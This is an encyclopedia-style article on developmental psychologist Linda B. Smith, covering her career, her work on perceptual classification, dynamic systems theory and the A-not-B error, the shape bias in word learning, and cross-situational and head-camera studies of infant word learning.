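# Linda B. Smith: career and research of a developmental psychologist

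## Education, career at Indiana and early research on similarity

Linda B. Smith (born 1951) is an American developmental psychologist and cognitive scientist who has worked at Indiana University Bloomington since 1977. She studies how infants and young children learn to recognise and name objects. In psychology she is best known for dynamic systems theory and her work on the shape bias. Dynamic systems theory, which she developed with Esther Thelen, holds that behaviour emerges from many interacting parts, with no single part controlling the others. The shape bias is young children's tendency to extend a new object name to things of the same shape. Her research matters to machine learning because small children can learn an object's name from very few examples, and Smith has used cameras worn on infants' heads to record what they see while they learn to do this. The National Academy of Sciences,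 which elected her in 2019, lists her under psychology first and computer and information sciences second.

### Posts and honours

Smith earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1973 and a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1977, according to *Linda Smith, PhD*, a tribute from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. *Linda B. Smith, Ph.D*, a page on the online academic genealogy Neurotree, lists Deborah Kemler, later Kemler Nelson, as her supervisor at Pennsylvania. Smith went straight to Indiana as an assistant professor. She became an associate professor in 1981, a full professor in 1985 and Chancellor's Professor in 1997, according to WIA Report's *Linda Smith Receives the Lifetime Achievement Award* (2019).

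Indiana University's roll of titled professors dates Smith's Distinguished Professorship to 2008. WIA Report gives 2007, but the university's date is preferable. In autumn 2008, the psychology department's newsletter (Indiana University, 2008) still listed her as Chancellor's Professor and chair of the department. She was already chair in May 2007, when the Indiana Daily Student's *Faculty members win awards, honors* (2007) reported her election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Her Indiana University directory page, *Linda Smith*, now lists both professorial titles and does not indicate that she has retired. The Cognitive Development Lab's *Current Lab Members* lists her as principal investigator.

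The American Psychological Association gave Smith its early career award in 1985, while she was doing the similarity research described below and before her main publications on dynamic systems or the shape bias. Her early research also contributed to her 2007 election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Among the grounds for her election, the Academy's *Linda B. Smith* lists first a formal theory of how perceptual categories develop that covers both children and adults, followed by her model of how language affects attention and her use of dynamical systems theory to study infants.

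In 2013 she won the David E. Rumelhart Prize, named after a psychologist who helped found neural network modelling of the mind. The Cognitive Science Society awards the $100,000 prize for "a significant contemporary contribution to the theoretical foundations of human cognition", and Smith was the second woman to receive it, according to WIA Report's *Linda Smith to Receive the 2013 Rumelhart Prize*. The American Psychological Association honoured her again the same year, this time for her whole career.

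Later awards mostly recognised her research on how children learn words. The Association for Psychological Science's *2018 William James Fellow* citation emphasises her shape bias studies because they showed how gradual, general-purpose learning could produce a learner who generalises quickly. The National Academy of Sciences recognises her for treating early name learning as a form of statistical learning, and for showing that the ability to learn a name from a few examples is itself learned. The Society of Experimental Psychologists' *2019 Awards* cites her "early classic work" on how children classify.

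### Wholes or separate dimensions

That early work addressed the old question of whether a young child first sees an object, such as a red ball, as an undivided whole or as a bundle of separate properties, such as colour, size and shape. Many developmental theorists held that perception starts out holistic and becomes differentiated with age, but describing perception as "holistic" did little to predict what a child would do in any particular task.

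Smith and Kemler (1977), in *Developmental Trends in Free Classification*, made the idea testable by borrowing a distinction the psychologist Wendell Garner had drawn for adults. Some pairs of dimensions are integral, meaning that adults perceive them as one thing. College students sorting colour chips by brightness, for example, slow down when saturation varies too, even though it is irrelevant to the task. Other pairs are separable. People can sort circles by size just as quickly when the angle of a line drawn inside them varies. Smith and Kemler proposed that some dimensions that adults perceive separately are integral for young children. If so, a five-year-old might fail to ignore irrelevant information because she does not yet perceive it separately from the relevant information, rather than because she lacks self-control.

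To test this they needed sets of objects that a person could sensibly group in two ways. Take three cards, each described by a pair of numbers for size and brightness:

- A = (1, 1)
- B = (1, 5)
- C = (2, 4)

A and B are the same size but four steps apart in brightness. B and C differ by one step in size and one in brightness. That makes them the closest pair overall, at two steps apart, since A and C are four steps apart in total. Someone who perceives size as a separate property has a reason to put A with B, while someone who perceives the cards as wholes should put B with C.

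The first experiment included 30 pupils at a school in suburban Philadelphia, ten each from kindergarten, second grade and fifth grade, with average ages of about 5 years 8 months, 7 years 11 months and 10 years 11 months. They saw irregular four-sided paper shapes in six sizes and six shades from near-white to black. Eight undergraduates had rated the differences beforehand so that a step in size would be roughly comparable to a step in brightness. On each trial the experimenter laid out three shapes and asked which two "go together", avoiding the phrase "most alike".

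Kindergarteners chose the exact match, the A–B kind of pair, in 40% of their systematic choices on one type of triad and 34% on another. Second graders chose it in 57% and 50%, and fifth graders in 66% and 68%. So with the three cards above, a five-year-old tends to pair B with C, an eight-year-old could go either way, and an eleven-year-old tends to pair A with B, though the fifth graders still chose the similar pair about a third of the time. The younger children were not choosing at random. Haphazard pairings never exceeded 10% for any triad in any age group, and when the shapes varied in colour and form, with only one possible match, kindergarteners found it 96% of the time.

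A second experiment, with 30 more children, addressed the possibility that the youngest had merely gone with a first impression. Each child had to divide four shapes into two pairs, which took kindergarteners much longer and sometimes several attempts. They still favoured overall similarity, which accounted for 58% and 61% of their responses on the two critical types of set, against 34% and 28% for exact matches. Fifth graders favoured exact matches by 80% to 18% and 68% to 31%. When children had produced both groupings and had to choose the best, kindergarteners mostly picked the one based on overall similarity and fifth graders the one based on exact matches.

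Even the kindergarteners talked about dimensions when asked why they had grouped the shapes as they had. When they grouped by an exact match, 78% of their explanations named the shared property, such as "little". A child who could not perceive size as a separate property should not be able to do that. Smith and Kemler suggested that dimensions might be integral at first glance but open to analysis with effort, as brightness and saturation are for adults. Alternatively, the children might perceive changes in many directions, including "bigger and darker at once", but have English words for only some of them. Both answers are possible, but they weaken the claim that young children perceive differently, since they allow that the child perceives size in some way.

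### The 1989 model

Over the next decade the case for a change in kind got weaker. Preschoolers could classify by one dimension when the task was simple and unhurried, and adults relied on overall similarity when the objects were complex or time was short. Aschkenasy and Odom (1982) argued that young children had been attending to single dimensions all along, choosing whichever one varied most. In the triad above that is brightness, and a child who looks only at brightness will also pair B with C. Kemler Nelson (1983), in *Exploring And Reexploring Issues Of Integrality, Perceptual Sensitivity, And Dimensional Salience*, replied that Aschkenasy and Odom's data were just what the original hypothesis predicted. Evans and Smith (1988) framed the question as whether young children do not perceive the dimensional structure or perceive it but have trouble using it.

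Smith (1989), in *A Model of Perceptual Classification in Children and Adults*, came down on the second side and gave up the position she had started from. She assumed that children and adults represent objects in much the same way, as combinations of dimensions, and asked how little would have to change with age to produce the trend. Her answer was two quantities. The first is how unevenly a person weights the dimensions when comparing two objects. The similarity of objects *i* and *j* is

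$$S_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}}, \qquad d_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\,|O_{ik} - O_{jk}|$$

where $O_{ik}$ is the value of object *i* on dimension *k* and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Similarity is 1 for objects at zero distance and falls away quickly as the distance grows. The second quantity is a power, $P$, that governs how much a person values each degree of similarity:

$$V_{ij} = S_{ij}^{\,P}$$

With $P = 1$, similarity counts for what it is. With $P = 100$, anything short of identity is worth almost nothing. A grouping is then good to the extent that the objects inside it are alike and the objects it separates are not:

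$$G(AB \text{ vs } C) = V_{AB}\,(1 - V_{AC})\,(1 - V_{BC})$$

On Smith's account, a young child sorting the three cards weights both dimensions about equally and has $P = 1$. The distance from A to B is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and from B to C it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The similarities are about 0.14 and 0.37, and the goodness of pairing B with C is 0.28, against 0.07 for A with B. An adult puts practically all the weight on one dimension and has a high $P$. With all the weight on size, A and B are at distance 0 and have a similarity of 1. B and C have a similarity of 0.37, which is practically 0 when raised to the hundredth power, so the goodness of pairing A with B is almost exactly 1.

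Smith's model also allows for a child who attends to one dimension at a time but does not yet treat identity as special. Such a child tries size, then brightness, and keeps whichever gives the better grouping. Here the outcome depends on how big the differences are, as the formulas show when each step on the cards counts for half a unit, one unit or two:

| Weights and $P$ | Step = 0.5 | Step = 1 | Step = 2 |
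|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, $P$ = 1 | BC 0.24, AB 0.09 | BC 0.28, AB 0.07 | BC 0.13, AB 0.02 |
| One dimension at a time, $P$ = 1 | BC 0.41, AB 0.15 | BC 0.34, AB 0.40 | BC 0.13, AB 0.75 |
| One dimension at a time, $P$ = 100 | BC 0, AB 1 | BC 0, AB 1 | BC 0, AB 1 |

The pattern of scores across a row matters, but the scores are not predicted percentages. Smith assumed only that people produce better groupings more often, and the formulas also score the options of putting all three cards together or leaving all three apart. Nobody had tested for this pattern, because earlier studies had not varied the size of the differences systematically.

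Smith then had ten people at each of six ages (2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 years, and undergraduates) sort triads of coloured circles with small, standard or extreme differences. The two- and three-year-olds never chose the exact match more often than the similar pair, as in the first row. The four- and five-year-olds switched from the similar pair to the exact match as the differences grew, as in the middle row. Eight-year-olds came closer to the adults, who favoured exact matches. The results partly support both sides of the earlier dispute. Children under four seem to compare objects on all dimensions at once, while slightly older ones seem to look at single dimensions, much as Aschkenasy and Odom had said. The results also cast some doubt on the 1977 interpretation, since kindergarteners aged five and a half may have paired B with C because the two were close in brightness alone.

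Another of her experiments examined whether children treat identity as special. Children received two copies each of two similar circles, so they could sort them into identical pairs without singling out any dimension. Two-year-olds did so only 26% of the time and more often put all four together, while three-year-olds made identical pairs 67% of the time and five-year-olds 92%. The two-year-olds could probably see the difference between the circles, because children of about that age had detected even smaller differences in a separate check.

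The weakest point is the meaning of $P$. Smith interpreted it as the standard people set for what counts as a good group. But it is mathematically the same as a parameter in an adult model by Robert Nosofsky, her colleague at Indiana, who interpreted it as a measure of how well a person can tell objects apart. Smith accepted that discrimination probably improves with age too, especially early on, but argued that this could not explain the whole trend because even the youngest children could distinguish the standard stimuli. That seems right for the older children, but the experiments cannot show how much each factor contributes, because they had ten participants per age and a fit that Smith described as qualitative.

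If the model is correct, what develops is the use of attention, and attention can shift with the task. Smith already had an example in 1989. In experiments with Barbara Landau and Susan Jones, three-year-olds who heard a new name for an unfamiliar artefact gave most weight to its shape.

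## Dynamic systems theory and the shape bias, 1988 to 2003

In the early 1990s Smith and her Indiana colleague Esther Thelen, who studied how infants learn to move, extended the idea that behaviour shifts with the task into a general theory of development. They edited *A Dynamic Systems Approach to Development* (1993), a volume of applications, and set out the theory in *A Dynamic Systems Approach to the Development of Cognition and Action* (1994). Over the same period Smith, Landau and Jones were trying to explain the shape bias.

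### Development without a plan

*Moving Toward a Grand Theory of Development* (Spencer, Clearfield and colleagues, 2006), a memorial article, traces Thelen's career from infants' stepping to reaching and on to cognition. Stepping is the simplest illustration of her and Smith's ideas. A newborn will make stepping movements if an adult holds it upright with its feet on a surface. These movements disappear at about two months and return towards the end of the first year. The usual explanation was that the maturing brain first suppresses a reflex and later takes control of the legs. Thelen noticed that young babies' legs gain fat faster than muscle. Babies who no longer stepped began stepping again when she held them in water, which supported some of their legs' weight. When she added small weights to the legs of babies who still stepped, they stepped less. These changes happened within minutes,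 so the brain's maturing or regressing could hardly explain them.

Thelen and Smith argued that development depends on many factors together, none of which contains instructions for the whole. A baby's stepping, for example, needs a certain pattern of neural activity, enough strength for the weight of the leg, a surface and an alert state, and the lack of any one of these may hold it back at a given age. *Dynamic Systems Theories*, their later handbook chapter, uses the example of a mountain stream, where a whirlpool can stay in the same spot for weeks although nothing in the water specifies it. The whirlpool lasts as long as the rocks, the slope and the flow stay roughly the same.

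Thelen and Smith's view put them at odds with most of developmental psychology. Piaget had described children as passing through stages, each with its own way of reasoning, but Thelen and Smith thought that children's abilities vary too much from task to task to fit such stages. Other psychologists credited infants with innate knowledge of objects. Thelen and Smith thought this left the origin of that knowledge unexplained, since even an embryo's form has to develop from an egg that doesn't have it. They also rejected the idea that the body merely carries out a central plan.

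Smith (2005) later described the opposing view as one that separates constant concepts from the variable processes of perceiving and acting. On that view, people use roughly the same mental representation whenever they class an animal as a dog. Smith asked whether a dynamic account must therefore give up concepts altogether. This question is awkward for the theory because people recognise dogs in very different circumstances, and a dynamic account has to explain that stability. "Everything interacts" could also be used to explain any result at all. Smith and Thelen needed a behaviour for which they could predict which changes would matter, and they chose the A-not-B error.

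### The A-not-B error

An experimenter hides a toy at place A while an infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least one such trial, the experimenter hides the toy at a nearby place B, again in full view. If a few seconds then pass, infants between about 7 and 12 months old tend to reach back to A. Jean Piaget, who first described the error, thought it showed an immature concept of objects. In his view, the infant does not yet understand that the toy exists independently of her actions, so she repeats the action that produced it last time.

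One problem with this explanation is that the error depends on details of the procedure. For example, infants make it less often when the two covers look different, and it is hard to see why the colour of a lid would give them a concept they lacked. In *Knowing in the context of acting*, Smith, Thelen and colleagues (1999) proposed that the error comes from the ordinary processes of looking, reaching and remembering, and can be explained without appealing to what infants believe about objects.

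Their most direct test used no toy. The experimenter drew the infant's attention to the lid at A, put it back and, after a short delay, let the infant reach. After several reaches to A, the experimenter did the same with the lid at B. Infants of 8 to 10 months still reached to A. Nothing was hidden, so they could not have been wrong about where a hidden object was. This shows that the error does not require a faulty object concept, though infants' understanding of objects may still play a part when there is a toy, since the same mistake could have more than one cause.

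In another experiment, infants sat for the A trials, and then an adult stood them up for the B trial. With this change, 8- and 10-month-olds reached correctly, as 12-month-olds normally do. Smith and Thelen proposed that infants remember earlier reaches partly by how the movement felt, so the memory of a seated reach is a poor guide to a standing one. They later reported a similar effect with wrist weights. Infants whose arms were weighted at A but not at B, or the reverse, did not make the error either. Piaget's account does not predict these results, because a change in posture or arm weight should not improve an infant's concept of an object.

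### The 2001 field model

Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, turned the explanation into mathematics. Gregor Schöner and Christian Scheier joined Thelen and Smith for this work. They represented the infant's plan to reach as a field, meaning a level of activation $u(x,t)$ for every possible direction of reach $x$ at each moment $t$. The infant reaches in the direction where activation is highest. In the standard notation for such fields, the activation changes according to

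$$\tau\,\frac{\partial u(x,t)}{\partial t} = -u(x,t) + h + S_{\text{task}} + S_{\text{spec}} + S_{\text{mem}} + \int w(x-x')\,f(u(x',t))\,dx'$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how slowly the field changes. The term $-u$ makes activation decay when nothing supports it, and $h$ is the level it settles to. $S_{\text{task}}$ is the input from what stays in view, which is two lids a certain distance apart. $S_{\text{spec}}$ is the specific cue, the hiding or waving of a lid, which is strong but brief. $S_{\text{mem}}$ is the trace of earlier reaches. The integral describes how directions affect one another. Directions close together increase each other's activation and those far apart reduce it, but only where activation is above a threshold. The function $f$ applies this threshold.

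A simplified case shows how a weak memory can beat a strong cue. Ignore the integral for a moment, and let $D$ be the activation at B minus the activation at A. The two lids look the same, so their inputs cancel. Once the cue at B has ended, the only remaining difference in input is a memory of strength $m$ in favour of A. If B is ahead by $D_0$ when the delay begins, then

$$D(t) = (D_0 + m)\,e^{-t/\tau} - m$$

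and A overtakes B at

$$t^{*} = \tau \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{D_0}{m}\right)$$

With $D_0 = 1$ and $m = 0.25$, this happens after about 1.6 $\tau$. With $m = 0.5$ it happens after 1.1 $\tau$, and with no memory of A it never happens. So an infant who may reach at once should succeed, one who has to wait should fail, and more practice at A should shorten the delay after which she can still reach correctly. If standing up makes the old memory less relevant, $m$ shrinks and she can wait longer.

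The integral matters for what changes with age. In later work on the same kind of model, Dineva and Schöner (2017) show that a field with fairly weak input stays dependent on it, while stronger input can produce a self-sustaining peak of activation. Thelen and her co-authors got a similar effect by raising $h$. In their simulated younger infant, activation at B fades with the cue. In the older one, neighbouring directions keep each other active, and activation at B stays highest through the delay. The same equation covers both ages, without adding anything like a new concept of objects for the older infant.

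### Memory and inhibition

The journal printed the model with commentaries. The most thorough criticism came from Adele Diamond, who had studied the error since the early 1980s. In *Looking closely at infants’ performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task*, Diamond (2001) argued that Smith and Thelen had studied a different task. Their lids were brown on a brown background and 12.5 cm apart, while other laboratories made the covers stand out and usually placed them 28 to 30 cm apart. Smith and Thelen gave six trials at A instead of the usual one or two. They also moved to B after a fixed number of trials even if the infant had just reached wrongly, and Diamond saw little sense in measuring whether infants persist in a response they had not reliably made.

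Some of Diamond's objections concerned the model itself. According to the model, practice at A should strengthen the memory, but in her data and in others' the error was as strong after one reach to A as after three. The number of reaches made a difference only when it was large, around 8 to 15. Infants also made the error when they had never reached to A and had only watched the experimenter take the toy from there, which was a bigger problem for a theory that relies on memories of movement. Diamond also rejected the suggestion by Thelen's group that the novelty of the task was essential, because infants she tested every two weeks for six months kept making the error, though at longer delays.

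In Diamond's own explanation, infants need working memory to keep the toy's location in mind and inhibition to stop themselves repeating an action that has just worked. She compared the error to dialling a friend's old number while intending to dial the new one. She tied both abilities to the prefrontal cortex, partly because monkeys with damage to one region of it fail the task under the same conditions as infants.

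Thelen, Smith and their co-authors had argued in their article that this account did not make clear why the number of reaches or the look of the lids should matter so much. They also thought the evidence on the brain was circular, since the main sign that the prefrontal cortex matures at this age was success on tasks like this one. Diamond answered that less distinct lids are harder to remember and more reaches are harder to inhibit, and that recordings of infants' brain activity provided separate evidence of maturation. She added that the model's two main ingredients, a fading cue and a lingering habit, are working memory and inhibition under other names.

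That last point has some merit. Both sides predict more errors with longer delays and stronger habits, and even the posture result fits Diamond's account if standing up weakens the habit. The field model has the advantage of showing how the two influences combine over time, and Smith and Thelen's approach first led researchers to try changing an infant's posture. The finding that watching is enough is harder for them to explain. They could allow watching to leave a trace in the field too, but that trace would not be a memory of the infant's own movement. Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, also questioned how embodied the model was. The equation has no term for arm weight or posture, so the modeller has to decide how much a change in either one weakens the memory.

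### Naming and shape

Smith's research on names also concerned behaviour that changes with the task. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Landau, Smith and Jones showed children an unfamiliar wooden object and called it a "dax". According to Scientific American, a researcher then brought out seven other objects, some with the dax's shape but a different size or material, and some with its size and texture but a different shape. The child was asked whether each one was a dax, or to choose the dax from a pair.

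Across four experiments, two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all gave more weight to shape than to size or texture. This bias was stronger at three than at two, and much stronger in adults. Children also showed it much more strongly when extending a name than when grouping objects that went together. If shape were just the most noticeable property, it should have dominated both tasks equally. Landau, Smith and Jones concluded that the bias comes from learning language.

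Smith and Jones then developed this into a four-step claim about attention. A child first learns names for particular things, such as a few cups and a few balls. She then learns what the members of each category have in common, such as that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. After learning enough of these categories, she generalises across them and expects any new object name to apply to things of the same shape. Finally, because she now attends to shape from the start, she learns further names faster. Most of the first 300 nouns that children learn name categories whose members adults judge to be similar in shape, so children have the examples they need for the third step.

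In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith, Jones and colleagues tested this by trying to give children the bias early. They recruited sixteen 17-month-olds, too young to extend names systematically by shape, and randomly assigned eight of them to training. Once a week for seven weeks, each of these children played with four pairs of objects, called "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. The children played with each pair for five minutes per session, so training totalled two hours and twenty minutes. The other eight children took the same tests without training.

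In week 8 the trained children extended the four names to new objects of the same shape 88% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The more important test, in week 9, used new names for objects the children had never seen. Trained children chose the shape match 70% of the time and untrained children 34%. Parents filled in a standard vocabulary checklist at the start and in week 8. Over that time the trained children gained an average of 41 object names, an increase of 256%, against 14 names, or 78%, in the control group. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

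A second experiment, with 24 children in three groups of eight, controlled for the possibility that weekly naming games had led parents to name more things at home. One group repeated the original training, shortened to six sessions. Another heard names just as often, but for two categories based on colour and two based on texture. The third played with the shape-based pairs but never heard them named. All three groups learned how their own categories worked, but only the first went on to extend unfamiliar names by shape, at 65% compared with 34% and 32% for the other two. Its object vocabulary was also larger than that of the colour-and-texture group by the fifth weekly session, and larger than that of the group that heard no names by the seventh.

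The comparison with the unnamed pairs is the most informative result, because it suggests that seeing things of the same shape together is not enough and that hearing their names contributes to the learning. Eager parents are also a less likely explanation, at least for the difference from the colour-and-texture group, whose parents had watched much the same naming games. Still, each group had only eight children, and the vocabulary counts came from parents. About 27 extra words from a few hours of play is a very large effect, and measuring its true size would require a much bigger sample. Smith and her colleagues noted that their categories were more purely shape-based than real ones, which may have sped up the learning.

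Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns* summarises a follow-up by Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (2004) that involved no training. They tested eight children every three weeks, starting when each could say fewer than 25 nouns. Attention to shape and the pace of noun learning rose together. The four steps predict this for ordinary development, though a correlation in eight children cannot show which caused the other.

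### What shape tells a child

Many psychologists agreed that children use shape but disagreed about why. On the rival view, a child who hears a new name wants to know what kind of thing it refers to, and uses shape because it is usually good evidence of kind. In *Word learning is ‘smart’*, Booth and Waxman (2002) described the same objects to three-year-olds in two ways. Children extended the name by shape alone when the description suited an artefact, and by shape and texture when it suited an animal. Since the objects were the same, the descriptions must have made the difference.

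Smith and three colleagues replied in 2003 that their account predicted this. They had never claimed that children always use shape. Jones and Smith had already taught children to extend names by both shape and texture when the objects had eyes. Words can direct attention in the same way. Children have mostly heard "hungry" or "asleep" used about things whose texture matters as well as their shape, so those words should make them attend to both. Hanako Yoshida and Smith had found the same pattern of results.

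Booth and Waxman disagreed. In one of their experiments, the objects had eyes but were described as artefacts, and the children followed the description. Booth and Waxman took this as evidence that children use a concept of what an object is, which can override its appearance. Smith's side could answer that two learned cues were in conflict and the verbal one was stronger. That may be right, but unless someone first measures the strength of each cue, an account based on learned cues can explain either result. The conceptual account does not by itself explain how children find out that texture matters for animals and much less for tools.

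The training study does not settle this either. It shows that learning names can produce attention to shape, which counts against the idea that the bias must be built in. But a shared name might also teach a child that two objects are the same kind of thing, and that shape shows which kind an object is. That would have produced the same results in the second experiment.

Others questioned how important shape was. Kemler Nelson, Smith's former supervisor, reported with colleagues in 2000 that two-year-olds will name artefacts by their function. In 2005 Cimpian and Markman argued that the shape bias itself resulted from how experimenters had set up their tasks. Smith and Larissa Samuelson replied in 2006 that critics kept rejecting a cruder theory than theirs, which had always held that attention to shape depends on context.

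Smith returned to the issue in 2018 as the last author of a review, *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, with Kucker, Samuelson and other colleagues. They maintained that the shape bias is robust, that it predicts later vocabulary growth, and that it may help to identify language disorders. They acknowledged that laboratories had defined and tested the bias in different ways, with different results, but they saw exact replication as only part of the remedy. They argued that if children's behaviour depends on the details of the task and on each child's history, the differences between studies are evidence about what causes that behaviour, and researchers should try to explain them.

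## Word learning from the infant's point of view, 2005 to 2022

In the shape bias experiments, an adult showed a child one object and named it, so the child knew which object the name went with. But in everyday life, parents direct several hundred utterances an hour at their children in rooms full of objects, often without making clear which word goes with which object. From the mid-2000s Smith, often working with Chen Yu, then a colleague at Indiana, studied how infants learn words despite this ambiguity.

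The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its best-known form in 1960. A stranger hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a field with a rabbit in it. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears, the grass or the whole field, and the stranger can't tell which from that one scene. Most research on children had examined how they might narrow the possibilities within a single scene, for example by using social cues from the speaker. Yu and Smith asked whether a learner could instead leave the meaning undecided at first and work it out over many scenes.

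### Learning across scenes

Suppose a child hears two new words, "bat" and "ball", while looking at a bat and a ball. Either word could go with either object. Later she hears "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog. If she keeps count of which objects were in view when she heard each word, she has this:

| Word heard | Bat in view | Ball in view | Dog in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bat" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
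| "ball" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "dog" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ball was there both times she heard "ball", and nothing else was, so it is the best candidate. The other two words are still tied. She could break the ties by assuming that the ball already has its name, or wait for more scenes. This is cross-situational learning, working out what a word means by tracking which objects are present across many occasions when it is heard. It doesn't solve all of Quine's puzzle. A child could use it to learn which object a word goes with, but not which aspect of the object, because a rabbit's ears, for example, are usually in view whenever the rabbit is.

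Computer simulations had shown that the method could work in principle. Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, tested whether people could use it. They gave 38 students 18 made-up words to learn for 18 uncommon objects, such as a facial sauna. Each trial showed two, three or four pictures and played the same number of words, in an order unrelated to the pictures' positions. With four of each, there were 16 possible pairings on every trial. The students heard each word six times, and training took under six minutes in each condition. Just before the test, many told the experimenters they were sure they knew none of the words. They then picked the picture for each word from four options, where guessing would give 4.5 correct out of 18. They averaged more than 16 with two pictures per trial, more than 13 with three and almost 10 with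 four.

A second experiment kept four pictures per trial and varied the number of words to learn. With nine words, students learned an average of 5.1 when they heard each word eight times and 5.5 when they heard each twelve times. With eighteen words heard six times each, they learned 9.5. Yu and Smith argued that a larger vocabulary can help because each wrong pairing then comes up less often. But students learned 57%, 61% and 53% of the words in the three conditions, so the larger set was not easier. It is still surprising that they did about as well with twice as many words and fewer repetitions.

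Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, adapted the task for 28 infants of about 12 months and 27 of about 14 months. Each infant sat on their mother's lap in front of a large screen, while the mother kept her eyes shut so she couldn't influence the result. There were 30 slides, each showing two brightly coloured shapes for four seconds while a recorded voice said two words, such as "bosa" and "manu". Each of the six words occurred ten times with its shape, and training took less than four minutes. In the test, infants heard one word four times and saw its shape beside another shape from the training. Infants tend to look longer at an object they hear named, so they would look longer at the right shape if they had learned the word.

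Both age groups looked reliably longer at the right shape, and 46 of the 55 infants did so on average. Each group reliably preferred the right shape for four of the six words. Both shapes had appeared equally often in training, so the infants can't simply have been looking at the more familiar one. But looking longer at a shape minutes after training is a weak form of knowing a word. The task was also far simpler than learning words in a kitchen, because the infants saw only two plain shapes at a time and the right shape was always present when they heard its word.

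### One guess at a time

Smith and Yu's results did not show how the infants had learned the words. They might have gradually strengthened links between words and everything in view, as in the table above, or they might have guessed at a meaning and dropped it if it didn't fit a later slide. Lila Gleitman, John Trueswell and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued for the second possibility, with learners keeping only one guess at a time.

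Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) began by making the scenes more realistic. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, they showed adults silent 40-second videos of parents talking to infants, with a beep where the parent had said a common word, and asked them to guess the word. At least half of the viewers guessed correctly for only 7% of the videos, all of which were for nouns. For 90% of the videos, fewer than a third did.

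In the next experiment, viewers saw five videos for each hidden word, with a made-up word such as "vash" in place of the beep. When the one clear video came first, 37% of final answers were right, compared with 9% when it came third and 10% when it came last. The order should not matter to a learner who accumulates evidence. Viewers who saw only unclear videos didn't improve. A wrong first guess seemed to interfere with later learning. When the clear video came last, 47% of viewers guessed correctly from it after a break of one to three days, compared with 22% without a break, presumably because the break let them forget their earlier mistakes.

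Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, then looked for the same pattern with simple pictures like Yu and Smith's. Fifteen students heard 12 made-up words five times each and clicked on one of five pictures each time. As a group they improved gradually, as if accumulating evidence. But after choosing the wrong picture for a word, students were right only about 20% of the time when they next heard it, the rate expected from guessing. The right object had been on the screen both times, but neither their clicks nor their eye movements showed any memory of it. Trueswell and colleagues reached the same conclusion from two further experiments, in which some trials had only two pictures.

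A larger experiment had a different result. In Yurovsky and Frank (2015), *An integrative account of constraints on cross-situational learning*, each person's first guess determined which object reappeared among new ones. For half the words, it was the object they had guessed, and for the other half, it was one they had seen but not guessed. Anyone who remembered only their own guess should have been at chance on the second half. The 1,196 online participants did better than chance on those words, with anywhere from two to eight objects on the screen and at every interval tested. However, they remembered their own guesses much better, and the difference grew with the number of objects. A follow-up experiment that changed the word on the second trial showed that participants weren't just choosing whichever object looked familiar.

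So adults can keep more than one possibility in mind, and the strict version of the single-guess account is wrong for them. Trueswell's experiment might have missed a weak memory of the other objects, because its main test had only 15 students and 11 other words came between repetitions of each word, a longer gap than any in Yurovsky and Frank's experiment. In their review *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023) favour a mixed account, in which learners gradually form associations and their explicit guesses influence which associations they form.

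The evidence on children is much less settled. Some studies suggest that young children keep only one guess about each word's meaning, while other researchers think gradual association is more common in children than in adults. Roembke and colleagues also note that few experiments have tested whether participants remember the words later, and that some researchers doubt the effect is robust in young children. Smith also had reservations, and in *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, she, Suanda and Yu described gaps in what researchers knew about whether infants really learn words this way.

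### Cameras on infants' heads

The muted videos had another problem, which Smith, Yu and Alfredo Pereira had pointed out in 2009. An adult watching a film of a parent and child sees the scene from across the room, so what stands out to the adult may not stand out to the child. Trueswell and colleagues acknowledged this. The finding that 90% of naming moments are unclear therefore applies to bystanders. Measuring how unclear they are to an infant would require recording the scene from the infant's position.

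Oppenheimer (2026) reports in *Baby Geniuses* that Yu used to point at things and tell his own children to look, until recordings from their point of view showed him that they couldn't see what he was pointing at.

Hanako Yoshida and Smith tested the method in *What's in View for Toddlers?* (2008) with children aged 18 to 24 months, who wore a small camera on the forehead. The camera recorded where the head pointed, not where the eyes looked, so the first experiment checked whether the two matched closely enough for the camera's picture to be a fair guide to what the children were looking at. The two matched well enough when children sat at a table with toys. In the second experiment, children played with toys and a parent, and hands were an important part of what they saw.

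The method has other limits, which matter more at home. For home recordings, Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, used a 22-gram camera fixed to a hat. Its field of view was 69 degrees wide but only 41 degrees high, so a toy in the infant's lap could easily be out of the picture. Eye trackers would have been unsafe on infants with no experimenter present, so the researchers relied on evidence that infants who are free to move mostly look towards the middle of the view in front of them. Parents also decided when to record, and a camera can't show whether an infant noticed a spoon in front of them.

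Yu and Smith's most direct evidence that the infant's view matters for learning came from toddlers at play. In *Embodied Attention and Word Learning by Toddlers* (2012), 18-month-olds and their parents both wore head cameras while the parents named new toys. Toddlers have short arms, so a toy they hold is close to their eyes, looks large and hides part of what is behind it. At such moments there was little doubt which object the parent meant. In a later test, the toddlers knew the names their parents had said when the named toy dominated their view, but not those said when the view was more cluttered. The toddlers' own actions thus solved much of Quine's problem. However, they chose what to hold, so those more interested in a toy may have both brought it closer and listened better.

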